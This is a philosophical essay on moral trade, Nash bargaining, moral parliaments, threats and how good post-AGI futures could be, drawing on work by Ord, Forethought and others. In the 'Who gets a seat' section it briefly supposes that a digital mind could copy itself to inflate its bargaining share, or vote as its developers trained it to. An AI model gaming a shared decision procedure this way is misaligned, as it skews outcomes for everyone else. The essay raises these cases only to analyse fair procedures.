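In *Moral Trade*, Ord (2015) defines the term as trade made possible by differences in the parties' moral views. In his main example, Victoria is a vegetarian because she cares about animals. Paul gives a tenth of his income to fight poverty but does not think animals matter morally. They agree that she will give 1 per cent of her income to fight poverty and he will stop eating meat. Each thinks the deal makes the world better, though neither has changed the other's mind.

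People can trade even if they want opposite things. Suppose Rebecca is about to give $1,000 to a campaign for gun rights and Christopher is about to give $1,000 to a campaign for gun control. The gifts would largely cancel out, so both would prefer that the full $2,000 go to Oxfam. Even if each thinks their own side's campaign is twice as effective as the other's, the two gifts together are worth only as much to each of them as $500 for their own side. They should therefore still agree to give to Oxfam if each thinks a dollar for Oxfam is more than a quarter as good as a dollar for their own campaign.

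Sometimes no simple deal is better for both parties than not trading. For example, two people could achieve much more by spending an afternoon on the same project, but each might slightly prefer working alone on their own project to helping with the other's. Ord suggests that they could toss a coin to choose the project. Alternatively, the person whose project they choose could redirect some charitable giving to a cause the other prefers, which will usually be better for both than the coin toss.

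Trust is the main practical obstacle. Victoria needs to know that Paul is keeping to his diet and that he would not have become a vegetarian anyway. Receipts, penalties and money held by a third party help ensure that people keep their promises, but contract law cannot establish what they would have done without the deal.

Ord thinks it makes no difference to moral trade whether moral disagreements are more like conflicting beliefs or conflicting desires, since both can support ordinary trade. People can therefore trade over a moral question that has no answer as easily as over one whose answer they have not found.

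Ann and Bill might try dividing up space. In an example from Forethought's essay, one group turns the Milky Way into a utopia that suits common-sense morality, total utilitarians take all the other galaxies, and both get nearly everything they want. If Bill only wants a small, very happy world to exist somewhere, he and Ann can divide space this way too. But if he wants a high average, the welfare of the people in Ann's galaxies also matters to him. Ten million people at level 90 and ten billion at level 10 have an average of about 10.1, so Bill would consider the divided universe hardly better than the large world alone.

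Ann and Bill would do better to look for a single world that both can accept. Suppose they could create a billion people at level 70. Ann would get a total of 70 billion instead of 100 billion, and Bill an average of 70 instead of 90. A coin toss between their original worlds would give Ann an expected total of about 50 billion and Bill an expected average of 50. If they judge gambles by expected value, both should prefer the compromise.

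### Nash bargaining

There may be many deals that both parties prefer to no deal. The standard way to choose one in bargaining theory is the Nash bargaining solution, which Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, adapt to conflicts between moral theories. It selects the deal with the largest value of:

(*u*₁ − *d*₁) × (*u*₂ − *d*₂)

Here *u*₁ and *u*₂ are the values of the deal to the two parties, and *d*₁ and *d*₂, which make up the disagreement point, are the values of what they get if they reach no agreement. Because the formula multiplies the parties' gains, it disfavours deals that leave either party with almost no gain. Doubling every number for one party doubles every product, so the same deal still scores highest. We can therefore use the formula without knowing how to compare the strength of a digital mind's preferences with the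 strength of a human's.

Suppose two groups have to divide one unit of resources. Each values every additional bit of resources as much as the last, and neither cares what the other does with its share. Without a deal, both would get nothing. If the first group's share is *x*, the product of their gains is *x*(1 − *x*), which is largest when *x* is 0.5, so they get half each.

Now suppose the groups' aims and the arguments for them stay the same, but the first group would keep 0.3 without a deal, while the second would still get nothing. The product is then (*x* − 0.3)(1 − *x*), which is largest when *x* is 0.65. The first group gets its 0.3 plus half of the remaining 0.7, and the second gets 0.35.

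Finally, suppose again that both would get nothing without a deal, but that 1 per cent of the resources fully satisfies the first group, perhaps because it wants only to preserve one planet. Up to that point, its satisfaction rises in proportion to its share. With less than 1 per cent, it would lose proportionally much more than the other group would gain, and it has no use for more. It therefore gets 1 per cent and the other group gets 99 per cent, so both have nearly everything they want.

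The result depends on the disagreement point and on how quickly each group's satisfaction rises with its share. Being easy to please can also be a disadvantage. If the first group's satisfaction were the square root of its share, it would get only a third of the resources and be 58 per cent satisfied. An equal split would leave it 71 per cent satisfied.

In bargaining theory, a utility curve of this shape also represents caution about gambles. But Greaves and Cotton-Barratt have to assume that every party follows expected utility theory, and they say they do not know how to adapt the method for parties that do not. Omar is one of these parties because he weights probabilities by a risk function.

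The disagreement point often reflects power. Tomasik (2013), in *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, imagines deep ecologists, who want to preserve wild ecosystems, and animal welfarists, who want to eliminate most of them to prevent suffering. Whichever side controls the first artificial general intelligence will get its way, an outcome worth 100 to that side and 0 to the other. Instead of racing, they could agree to keep the species that ecologists value most and have fewer wild animals overall. If the ecologists have an 80 per cent chance of winning, the Nash solution is worth about 88 to them and 34 to the welfarists. With even odds, it is worth about 63 and 61. The welfarists do much worse in the first case only because they are weaker. Tomasik concedes that compromise bargains are "necessarily weighted by power".

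Some parties would rather fight than bargain. If the value of a happy brain rises with the square of its size, a brain made from half of all matter is worth only a quarter as much as one made from all of it. Someone with this view would prefer an even chance of getting everything to a guaranteed half.

### What makes trade easier or harder

In some cases, the parties do not have to divide resources. Moorhouse and MacAskill call two views resource-compatible if the same resources can almost fully satisfy both. Some people might care only about bliss and others mainly about wisdom, but they could agree to create a society whose members are both blissful and wise. If each side thought this society 90 per cent as good as its own ideal, both would much prefer it to receiving half of the resources.

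Similar views can be less compatible than very different ones. Two people may agree that worship matters more than anything else but worship different gods, and no act of worship will satisfy them both. Each might gain more from a deal with an environmentalist than from a deal with the other. The two hedonists who value different kinds of experience have the same problem. So people could agree about almost everything after reflection and still have little to offer each other on the question that remains.

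The outcome also depends on when the bargain is made. Today, many people would be content with a long and comfortable life, which would take a tiny fraction of the resources in space. Once they are rich enough to have that, they may want more galaxies for their own sake, however many they already have. Under the Nash solution, a group whose wants changed this way could get half of the resources instead of 1 per cent. People also do not yet know where reflection will take them, so they may be more willing to accept a common process of reflection now than after finding out whose values it favours.

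Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) argues that some deals have to happen early or not at all. Suppose the United States and China each have an even chance of gaining a decisive advantage from advanced AI. The winner will control 10,000 units of resources and the loser 1. If each tenfold increase in resources is worth the same to them, this gamble is only as good as a guaranteed 100 units, so both should much prefer an agreement to take 5,000 each. But once one side's chance of winning rises above about 92 per cent, that side will prefer the gamble to an even split.

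People might sign away their share of the future before they understand it. In the 1990s, the Russian government gave every citizen a voucher for a share of the national wealth, and most people sold theirs almost immediately for trivial sums. Forethought suggests limiting how much anyone can commit, perhaps to 10 per cent of their future resources, and cancelling deals that turn out to have been unwise given what people could have known at the time. Deals between great powers would also be hard to enforce, because no stronger power exists to punish a side that breaks a deal.

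The same paper describes bets on moral questions. Ava might want more resources if the total view is roughly correct, while Ben might care less about having them in that case. They could agree that Ben will pay Ava if an AI they both trust eventually decides for the total view, and that Ava will pay Ben if it decides against it. This works if the question has an answer. If it has none, a good arbiter should cancel the bet, and an arbiter that names a winner is relying on its own starting values.

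### Threats

A group can get a better deal by making the other side's disagreement point worse. Suppose our two groups would have split the resources equally, but the first can commit itself to doing something, if they fail to agree, that the second considers as bad as getting half the resources would be good. If the first group loses nothing by making the threat, the second group's fallback drops from 0 to −0.5, and the Nash solution raises the first group's share from 0.5 to 0.75, even though the threat is never carried out.

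Moorhouse and MacAskill give the example of someone who does not care about animals and threatens to mistreat many of them unless an animal lover hands over resources. People with decent values may be less willing to make such threats, so they could lose most of what they have to people who are more willing.

The outcome is even worse if people carry out their threats. Suppose they spend 1 per cent of all resources on making the worst things they can and the other 99 per cent on good things. Forethought calculates that if good and bad count equally, this reduces the value of the future by only 2 percentage points. But if bad things count 100 times as much as good things, the future is worse than nothing.

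Banning threats is the obvious remedy, but threats are hard to define. Extortion by violence is clearly a threat, and asking for money because you will be sad without it is clearly not. Ord describes a case in between, where someone who thinks animals have no moral value starts eating meat in the hope that others will pay him to stop. A rule against threats needs a baseline for how people would otherwise have behaved, and the parties may disagree about the baseline too.

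### Voting, lotteries and moral parliaments

People could agree on a procedure instead of bargaining freely. *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (Newberry and Ord, 2021) proposes one for a person who is unsure which moral theory is correct. She imagines a parliament in which each theory has delegates in proportion to how likely she thinks it is to be true, and does what the parliament would decide.

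Newberry and Ord give the example of Kira, who is choosing between pork pie, linguine with clams and lentil curry. She is 40 per cent confident that only human welfare matters, 30 per cent that pigs also matter but clams do not, 10 per cent that all animals matter, and 20 per cent that eating pork is always wrong. If she follows her favourite theory, she will order the pie. If she picks the dish most likely to be permissible, she will order the clams, which have a 50 per cent chance of being so. Newberry and Ord think the delegates would probably negotiate and agree on the curry, since none of them strongly objects to it. Kira could therefore order any of the three dishes, depending on her procedure.

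This method does not directly help Maya if her question is indeterminate, because she has no probabilities for allocating the seats. A real parliament can allocate seats by counting supporters. Suppose 60 delegates favour Ann's large world, 40 favour Bill's small one, and the compromise world of a billion people at level 70 is also available.

| Procedure | Result |
|---|---|
| Majority vote without bargaining | Large world |
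| Lottery weighted by votes, without bargaining | 60 per cent chance of the large world, 40 per cent chance of the small one |
| Bargaining, with the lottery if talks fail | Compromise world |
| Bargaining, with a majority vote if talks fail | Large world |

Under the lottery, the expected total for Ann's side is about 60 billion and the expected average for Bill's side is 42, so both prefer the compromise. If a majority vote is the fallback, Ann's side will get the large world and has no reason to accept less, unless Bill's side can offer something on another issue.

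For this reason, Newberry and Ord recommend a lottery in which each option's chance of winning equals its share of the votes. It protects minorities from permanent defeat and gives even a large majority a reason to negotiate. However, an option that almost everyone rejects can win, which might be tolerable for a minor choice but is alarming for a permanent one that affects everyone. Newberry and Ord therefore propose that the imaginary delegates bargain as if a lottery will decide, and that the option with the most votes then wins, although real delegates would soon notice that no lottery takes place.

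Majority voting can also let a majority ban things that it values little and a minority values a great deal, as Moorhouse and MacAskill think may have happened with psychedelic drugs. Another problem is that majority preferences can form a cycle. Suppose a third of the delegates rank three options A, B, C, another third B, C, A, and the rest C, A, B. Two-thirds then prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A. If they vote on A against B and then put the winner against C, C wins. If they start with B against C and then put the winner against A, A wins, so whoever sets the order of the votes decides the result.

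### Can a fair procedure make the result legitimate?

Suppose nobody makes threats, everyone has an equal say, and the parliament chooses the compromise world. One could argue that this procedure makes the choice legitimate even if no answer is correct. The argument looks stronger for open questions than for questions with a correct answer, which a fair vote can get wrong. If no ranking of the worlds is determinately correct, the losers cannot complain that the vote missed the right one. They could complain only of unfair treatment, and in this case they were treated fairly.

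The argument applies only to options that are not determinately wrong. If the majority voted to fill the world with misery, the fairness of the vote would not justify the result. So we first have to agree on which questions are open, and Ann may not agree that hers is. If she is sure that the total view is correct, she will think the parliament has thrown away 30 billion units of happiness. She could still accept the result as a reasonable way to live with people who disagree, but that reason for respecting fair procedures applies whether or not the question has an answer. Indeterminacy would remove the complaint that the result is determinately wrong, but it would not give the procedure any extra authority.

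Everyone's agreement to a deal does not show that it was fair. The group that accepts 0.35 does so because it would otherwise get nothing. If the other group stole the 0.3 it would keep without a deal, the theft makes the agreement unjust too. Such a deal may also last only as long as the balance of power behind it.

The more basic objection is that fairness, like idealised reflection, has free parameters. We could give an equal say to each person or to each moral view. In the example, Ann's side would have 60 per cent of the votes under the first rule and half under the second. We also have to choose a voting rule, a fallback, and whether to decide issues one at a time or all together. Newberry and Ord admit that specifying their parliament fully may be about as hard as working out the ideal form of government.

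Some procedures are still better than others. Any plausible standard of fairness rules out extortion, and probably also a system in which the same 51 per cent of people win every vote. But several procedures would remain, and they can select different worlds, as the table shows.

### Who gets a seat

Ord notes that a moral trade can make things worse by the standards of people outside it. A vote can do the same, so a fair procedure needs a rule about whom to include. Many of those with the most at stake in the questions about population and digital minds could not trade or vote in the ordinary way.

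Animals have nothing to bargain with, so in Ord's example they benefit only because Victoria is willing to give something up for them. Moorhouse and MacAskill hope that a minority who care about digital minds could similarly trade with an indifferent majority for better treatment of them, if the majority would have to give up little to provide it. Such trades might do a great deal of good, but they protect animals and digital minds only as far as someone with resources cares about them.

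The decision determines which future people will exist. If we reserve seats for everyone who might live in either world, the large world has a thousand times as many potential supporters as the small one. If we give seats only to people alive now, we exclude nearly everyone the decision affects. We could appoint trustees for future people, but we would have to tell them whether merely possible people count, which is much of what Ann and Bill disagree about.

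If digital minds take part in the bargaining, a party could gain by copying itself. Under the Nash solution, ten parties with linear, incompatible aims, who get nothing if they fail to agree, receive a tenth each. So if one of two such parties can have itself counted as nine, its share rises from a half to nine-tenths. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's version avoids this by giving each moral theory a weight, which identical copies of the theory would have to share. Under the same rule, a thousand copies of a mind would count as one party, but whether they should count as one or a thousand is disputed. Developers could also train digital minds to vote as the developers wish, in which case giving such a mind a place in the bargaining would in effect give its developer a second one. *AI and Political Theory* (2026), a survey of the field, describes the possibility of AI rights as contested.

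AI Frontiers' *AI Will Be Your Personal Political Proxy* suggests that each person could have an AI trained on their needs, beliefs and political preferences, and that millions of these proxies could debate and vote in a legislature. This would make it much easier to negotiate over many issues at once. But anyone who built proxies for those who cannot speak for themselves would have to settle part of the dispute before the legislature met. A possible person has no beliefs or preferences on which to train a proxy, and the builders of a chicken's proxy would have to decide how much a chicken's suffering counts against a human's convenience.

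## How much depends on what partial convergence leaves open

Moorhouse and MacAskill think moral disagreements could matter a lot even if people who reflect well end up agreeing about most moral questions. A future that goes right in most respects, they argue, may still lose most of the value it could have had. A great deal would then depend on how bargaining, voting or one ruler's values settled the last few questions.

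### Near-best and mostly great futures

Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* defines a best feasible future as one at least as good as the 99.99th percentile of the ways things could go. A near-best future has at least 90 per cent of that value, and a mostly great future has at least 50 per cent. The paper sets this scale using gambles between a best feasible future and extinction.

Moorhouse and MacAskill test our intuitions with a future they call common-sense utopia. A hundred billion people live on Earth or nearby, wonderfully happy and free to do almost anything that harms nobody. There is no war, nature has recovered and animals hardly suffer. Moorhouse and MacAskill think this future could have a serious flaw that its inhabitants never notice, even though many of us would call it mostly great. It might be tiny compared with what was possible, or its inhabitants might own digital minds that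 never complain but whose lives are much worse than they could be.

They suggest that one flaw can do so much damage because the value of a future may be the product of several factors. Similarly, someone with good friends, good health and a good job who suffers from severe depression may have a wellbeing closer to the median than to that of the best lives. Their model multiplies together factors that each independently take a value between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. A future that scores 0.94, 0.98, 0.03, 0.89, 0.99 and 0.87 averages 0.78, but the product is only about 0.02.

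Each unsettled factor has an average of 0.5, so it halves the expected value. Suppose there are ten factors and reflection leads everyone to settle eight of them perfectly. The expected value is then 25 per cent of the maximum, and the chance of exceeding half the maximum is about 15 per cent. If reflection settles only five, the expected value is about 3 per cent of the maximum, and the chance of exceeding half is less than one in a thousand.

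In Forethought's introduction to the series, MacAskill uses similarly low estimates to compare ensuring humanity's survival with improving the future if it survives. Suppose humanity has an 80 per cent chance of surviving this century, and a future in which it survives is on average 10 per cent as good as the best feasible one. Removing every threat to survival would add 2 percentage points to the expected value of the future. Making every surviving future as good as the best feasible one would add 72 points, or 36 times as much. But selfishness, cruelty and factual mistakes account for some of those 72 points, so they do not measure how much depends on open moral questions.

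### Testing the product model

The low figures depend on how the factors combine. The table shows the expected value, as a share of the maximum, under four assumptions.

| How ten factors combine | Eight settled perfectly | Five settled perfectly |
|---|---|---|
| They multiply and are independent | 25% | 3% |
| They multiply, and the unsettled ones always have the same value | 33% | 17% |
| They multiply and are independent, but each counts in full once it reaches 0.5 | 56% | 24% |
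| We take their average | 90% | 75% |

The total view multiplies the number of people by their average wellbeing, so a failure in either ruins the result. But it adds the value of different galaxies together, so a failure in one doesn't reduce the value of the others.

Factors may also be correlated. A society that thinks carefully about what makes human lives go well will probably think carefully about digital minds too. Such correlation raises the expected value even if each factor's average stays the same, because failures then tend to occur together in futures that one failure would have ruined anyway.

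The third row of the table fits goods we can have enough of. Some freedom may be essential to a good society, but once people can live more or less as they choose, further options may add little.

The model also assumes that an unsettled factor is as likely to score 0.1 as 0.9. If people who disagreed after reflection still scored 0.95 by one another's standards on each of ten factors, the product would be about 60 per cent of the maximum. The argument from free parameters makes it likely that some disagreements survive reflection, but we need a further argument to show that they greatly reduce the value achieved.

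### Views that few futures satisfy

Moorhouse and MacAskill make that argument by looking at how different moral views assign value. They call a view *easygoing* if many of the futures we might get without deliberately aiming for the best would be mostly great by its standards, and *fussy* if very few would be.

The total view is fussy because value rises in proportion to resources. Humanity could reach about 20 billion galaxies, so an ideal society that filled only the Milky Way would achieve about one 20-billionth of the possible value. People would also have to use the galaxies in the right way. Forethought expects the best uses of matter and energy to produce far more value than almost any others, just as a few experiences seem far better than the rest.

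A view can set an upper limit on value without being easygoing. If the limit applies to the whole universe, which may contain vast numbers of other civilisations, ours can change the total only slightly. Over such a small range, value is still almost proportional to resources.

A limit on the value of humanity's own contribution avoids this problem, but we still have to decide how good and bad things combine. Suppose good and bad things have separate but equal limits, and a common-sense utopia around one star provides more than half of the maximum value from good things. Then, in a civilisation spread over 10²² stars, one star's worth of equally bad things would be enough to stop the future from being mostly great.

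If we instead subtract the bad from the good before applying the limit, the view becomes easygoing but has an odd implication. A future with a million galaxies of suffering, exactly balanced by happiness elsewhere, would be only as good as extinction, but adding a common-sense utopia around a single star would make it mostly great. The view may also favour extinction if there is no limit on how bad things can get.

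Moorhouse and MacAskill conclude that most plausible views are fussy. Their argument covers only views that can rank every pair of futures, which they acknowledge is a very substantive assumption. If Broome's neutral range exists and is wide, filling the galaxies with people might be neither better nor worse than stopping at common-sense utopia. So part of the apparent shortfall depends on how we value extra people, and that question is one of the leading candidates for having no answer.

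It is also unclear what follows for someone who is unsure which view is right. Suppose you have equal confidence in three views, an unbounded one on which common-sense utopia is worth 0.0001 and two bounded ones on which it is worth 0.8. The average is about 0.53, so common-sense utopia barely counts as mostly great. But this assumes that the difference between extinction and the best feasible future matters equally on all three views, and Moorhouse and MacAskill think it should count for more on the unbounded one.

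A small fraction of an enormous value can still be large. In *Better Futures Discussion Thread*, Moorhouse warns against thinking of a future as barren just because it achieves only a tiny share of what was possible. The joy and freedom in common-sense utopia would be real and could far exceed everything people have enjoyed so far.

### What is lost if there was no right answer?

All of these percentages compare a future with the best one by some standard. If several standards are permissible and none is correct, people who follow one of them make no mistake. Suppose reflection settles eight factors and the other two depend on questions that have no answer. People make no mistake however they decide those questions, so it is hard to see why we should say they can expect to lose 75 per cent of the value.

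We can still measure a loss by one fixed view. Creating the small world loses almost everything by Ann's standard, and creating the large one loses 89 per cent by Bill's. Either choice therefore loses almost everything by one of their standards, but this does not show that anyone chose badly.

Forethought's argument has this form for anyone who rejects objective moral facts. MacAskill suggests that such readers replace "the correct moral view" with the preferences they would have after ideal reflection. Ann can then work out how much she stands to lose, but Maya can't, because her reflection could lead her to either ranking.

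Other losses do not depend on whose view we use. Suppose people could have created a world of ten billion people at level 50, but chose one of the two original worlds instead. The toy formula ranks both original worlds below this third one for every exponent *a* from 0.1 to 1. Choosing the large world at level 10 loses 80 per cent of the value on every sharpening. Choosing the small world loses about 10 per cent if *a* is 0.1 and 99.8 per cent if *a* is 1, so it is determinate that some value is lost, but not how much.

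We could also measure losses by what people alive now care about. Suppose our descendants redesign themselves to be perfectly content with lives that nearly all of us would find empty. Even if no moral standard condemns this, we have a reason to try to prevent it, as we might try to save a language or a forest we love. It is less clear how much authority our preferences should have. Forethought notes that many past societies would be appalled by how little we care about honour and warrior virtues, and few of us think we should live differently to please them.

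In *The “Moral Uncertainty” Rabbit Hole, Fully Excavated*, Gloor rejects the common feeling that what we do matters much less if morality leaves such questions open. Someone who devotes her life to preventing misery does so because of what misery is like, and learning that another thoughtful altruist could choose a different aim need not make her care less.

This answers the objection for people who already have a view. Ann and Bill each have strong reason to care how their question is settled. But an impartial observer who accepts that it has no answer has no reason to hope that Ann wins rather than Bill. For that observer, the stakes depend on how likely people are to end up with something worse on every sharpening, and we can't get that probability from the product model.

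### Acting as if reflection will converge

Moorhouse and MacAskill argue in Forethought's essay on convergence that even if other people's reflection is unlikely to lead them to your values, you should act mainly as if convergence will be broad, rather than seek as much power as possible, because you can achieve more if convergence is broad.

Suppose first that there is almost no convergence. You have a billionth of all power, and the future is on course to be worth, by your values, one hundred-millionth of what it would be worth if you had all the power. If you spend your life seeking power and multiply your share by a hundred, the future will be worth about one millionth of that amount.

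Now suppose a good share of humans, aliens and AI systems would converge under good conditions. Suppose also that humanity has an 80 per cent chance of surviving, and that a future in which it survives is worth 10 per cent of the best feasible one. Raising the chance of survival by one in 100,000 would then increase the expected value of the future by a millionth of the value of the best feasible one. MacAskill thinks that someone who devotes their life to humanity's survival can raise the chance by more than that, and so achieve more than the power-seeker in the first case.

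They give less weight to a third possibility, in which humans converge with one another but not with aliens or AI systems, because they doubt that a shared human nature could produce such exact agreement.

The probability of each possibility matters as well as how much you could achieve in it. If you think almost no convergence is nine times as likely as broad convergence, it makes sense to act on broad convergence only if you could achieve more than nine times as much in it. We also need a common scale to compare a millionth of the best future by your own values with a millionth of a future that nearly everyone would endorse. MacAskill says he would care more about the second, but calls this reason much more debatable.

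Another limit is that the scenarios differ in who converges but not in which questions they agree on. Suppose everyone comes to agree about cruelty and slavery but stays divided over population size. The wager then gives Ann and Bill a reason to protect humanity and its capacity to reflect, but it doesn't help them choose between their worlds.

Gloor considers a closely related wager, acting as if moral realism is true in case it is. He understands realism as the claim that philosophically sophisticated people would converge after ideal reflection. He compares moral views to mountains. In fog, you cannot tell whether there is one mountain or several, so it makes sense to keep looking. If you see several and have no favourite, you lose nothing by looking further in case they are parts of one larger mountain.

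If you have already settled on a moral view, returning to an open-minded search means giving it up, and Gloor argues that this loss would be as bad as missing the moral truth. He thinks the same kind of conviction moves people whether or not everyone else would come to share it. What matters under realism therefore doesn't automatically outweigh what matters without it. How far you should defer to further reflection depends on how likely you think realism is.

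So the wager works for Maya, who has no settled ranking, but has less force for Ann. However, a conviction can feel firm for bad reasons, which is a difficulty for Gloor. If Ann is confident only because of the order in which she read two books, she may have less to lose than she thinks. Gloor accepts that people can mistake moral views for separate ones when further reflection would lead them to the same view.

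A reader commenting on Gloor's post asks how it can be safe to form moral convictions while we are so confused about consciousness. Gloor agrees that people should usually wait on that question, which he thinks is not urgent. But he thinks other questions can't be postponed, such as whether to devote your life to helping others, because you answer them by how you live in the meantime.

### Avoiding what is worse on every sharpening

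Some precautions make sense whether or not the open questions have answers. The clearest is to avoid any outcome that is worse than an available alternative on every sharpening. Choosing such an outcome would be a mistake if one of the sharpenings is correct, and no one could reasonably prefer it even if none is.

The more sharpenings we admit, even out of caution, the fewer comparisons the rule can settle. It ranks the world of ten billion people at level 50 above the small world if we allow only exponents of at least 0.1, but not if we also allow an exponent of 0, on which numbers make no difference. If we admit a view on which preventing misery matters far more than creating happiness, the rule may not even settle whether extinction would be bad.

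Avoiding every *risk* of such an outcome would also mean giving up most good futures, because almost any ambitious plan has some chance of ending in misery. A society that did this would be adopting an extreme attitude to risk, and the right attitude to risk is itself one of the things in dispute.

### Keeping choices reversible

We have a reason not to settle an open question for later generations if they might understand it better or want to settle it themselves. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025) proposes that major new laws and institutions should expire unless people renew them. Thomas Jefferson thought every law should lapse after 19 years, because he believed the earth belongs to the living. Intelsat, an international project that built the first global network of communications satellites, began under interim agreements. Its members started negotiating permanent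 ones after five years, and these took effect four years later. The chance to reconsider helped persuade countries other than the United States to join.

MacAskill thinks temporary rules are especially suitable for the rights of AI systems and the use of resources in space. But an expiry date does not make everything reversible. People who settle a distant galaxy under a temporary agreement will still be there when it lapses. If a digital mind's protection against deletion lapses, the mind may be deleted before a later vote can restore the protection.

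Keeping choices reversible also favours some moral views over others, in this case Bill's over Ann's. If we create the small world first, we can still add people later, but we cannot go from the large world to the small one without killing people or waiting for the population to shrink.

How bad it is to wait depends on how we measure the loss. Suppose a good future would last a million years. On the total view, starting it a century late loses one ten-thousandth of its value. If the delay also adds a 0.1 per cent chance of extinction, the expected loss from that risk is ten times as large. For people alive now, a century's delay could mean losing everything they hoped to see.

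Some opportunities also disappear as people learn more. For example, rivals will make some power-sharing deals only while neither knows who will be stronger. Forethought's *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?* points out that these deals could leave more moral views with a share of the future. So waiting can rule out some outcomes.

Slowing down the development of AI carries its own risks. MacAskill thinks most political leaders would want to slow a very rapid acceleration, but each country would be tempted to break an agreement and race ahead. A country with a large enough lead could slow down safely, but that lead might let it dominate everyone else. Even people who want a pause disagree about when. In *Better Futures Discussion Thread*, one participant wants it immediately, to leave more time for work on moral questions. Another replies that a pause could do perhaps ten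 times as much good later, when AI systems could help with that work.

### Preserving moral diversity

MacAskill uses the word *viatopia* for a society that can guide itself towards a near-best future without yet knowing what that future would be like. He thinks such a society would probably let many moral views flourish and keep many futures possible.

If moral questions have answers, diversity makes it more likely that someone with influence will find them. Suppose one person in a thousand would reach the correct view and act on it. A ruling group of ten people chosen at random has about a 1 per cent chance of including such a person, while a group of 10,000 is almost certain to include one. If there are no answers, diversity can let more people have a future they value.

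How much people gain from this depends on what they want. Suppose ten groups have incompatible aims, and each values an outcome in proportion to the share of resources it gets. By expected value, a guaranteed tenth is no better for each group than a one-in-ten chance of getting everything. Omar, who squares the probability of the better outcome, would value the lottery at 0.01 and the guaranteed tenth at 0.1, so he would much prefer to share. But by each group's standards, the shared future is still far from mostly great.

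Diversity is much cheaper when some views need few resources, and Moorhouse and MacAskill recommend setting aside a small share for them.

The main danger is that a society open to every view must also deal with people who want to create suffering, or who threaten to create it to get their way. On a view that counts good and bad things separately, even a very small group of such people could stop the future from being mostly great. Forethought therefore recommends trying hard to prevent destructive threats, even if that takes considerable sacrifice. Preventing them would require an authority strong enough to stop people anywhere from carrying them out, and whoever controlled that authority could use it to suppress the diversity it was supposed to protect.
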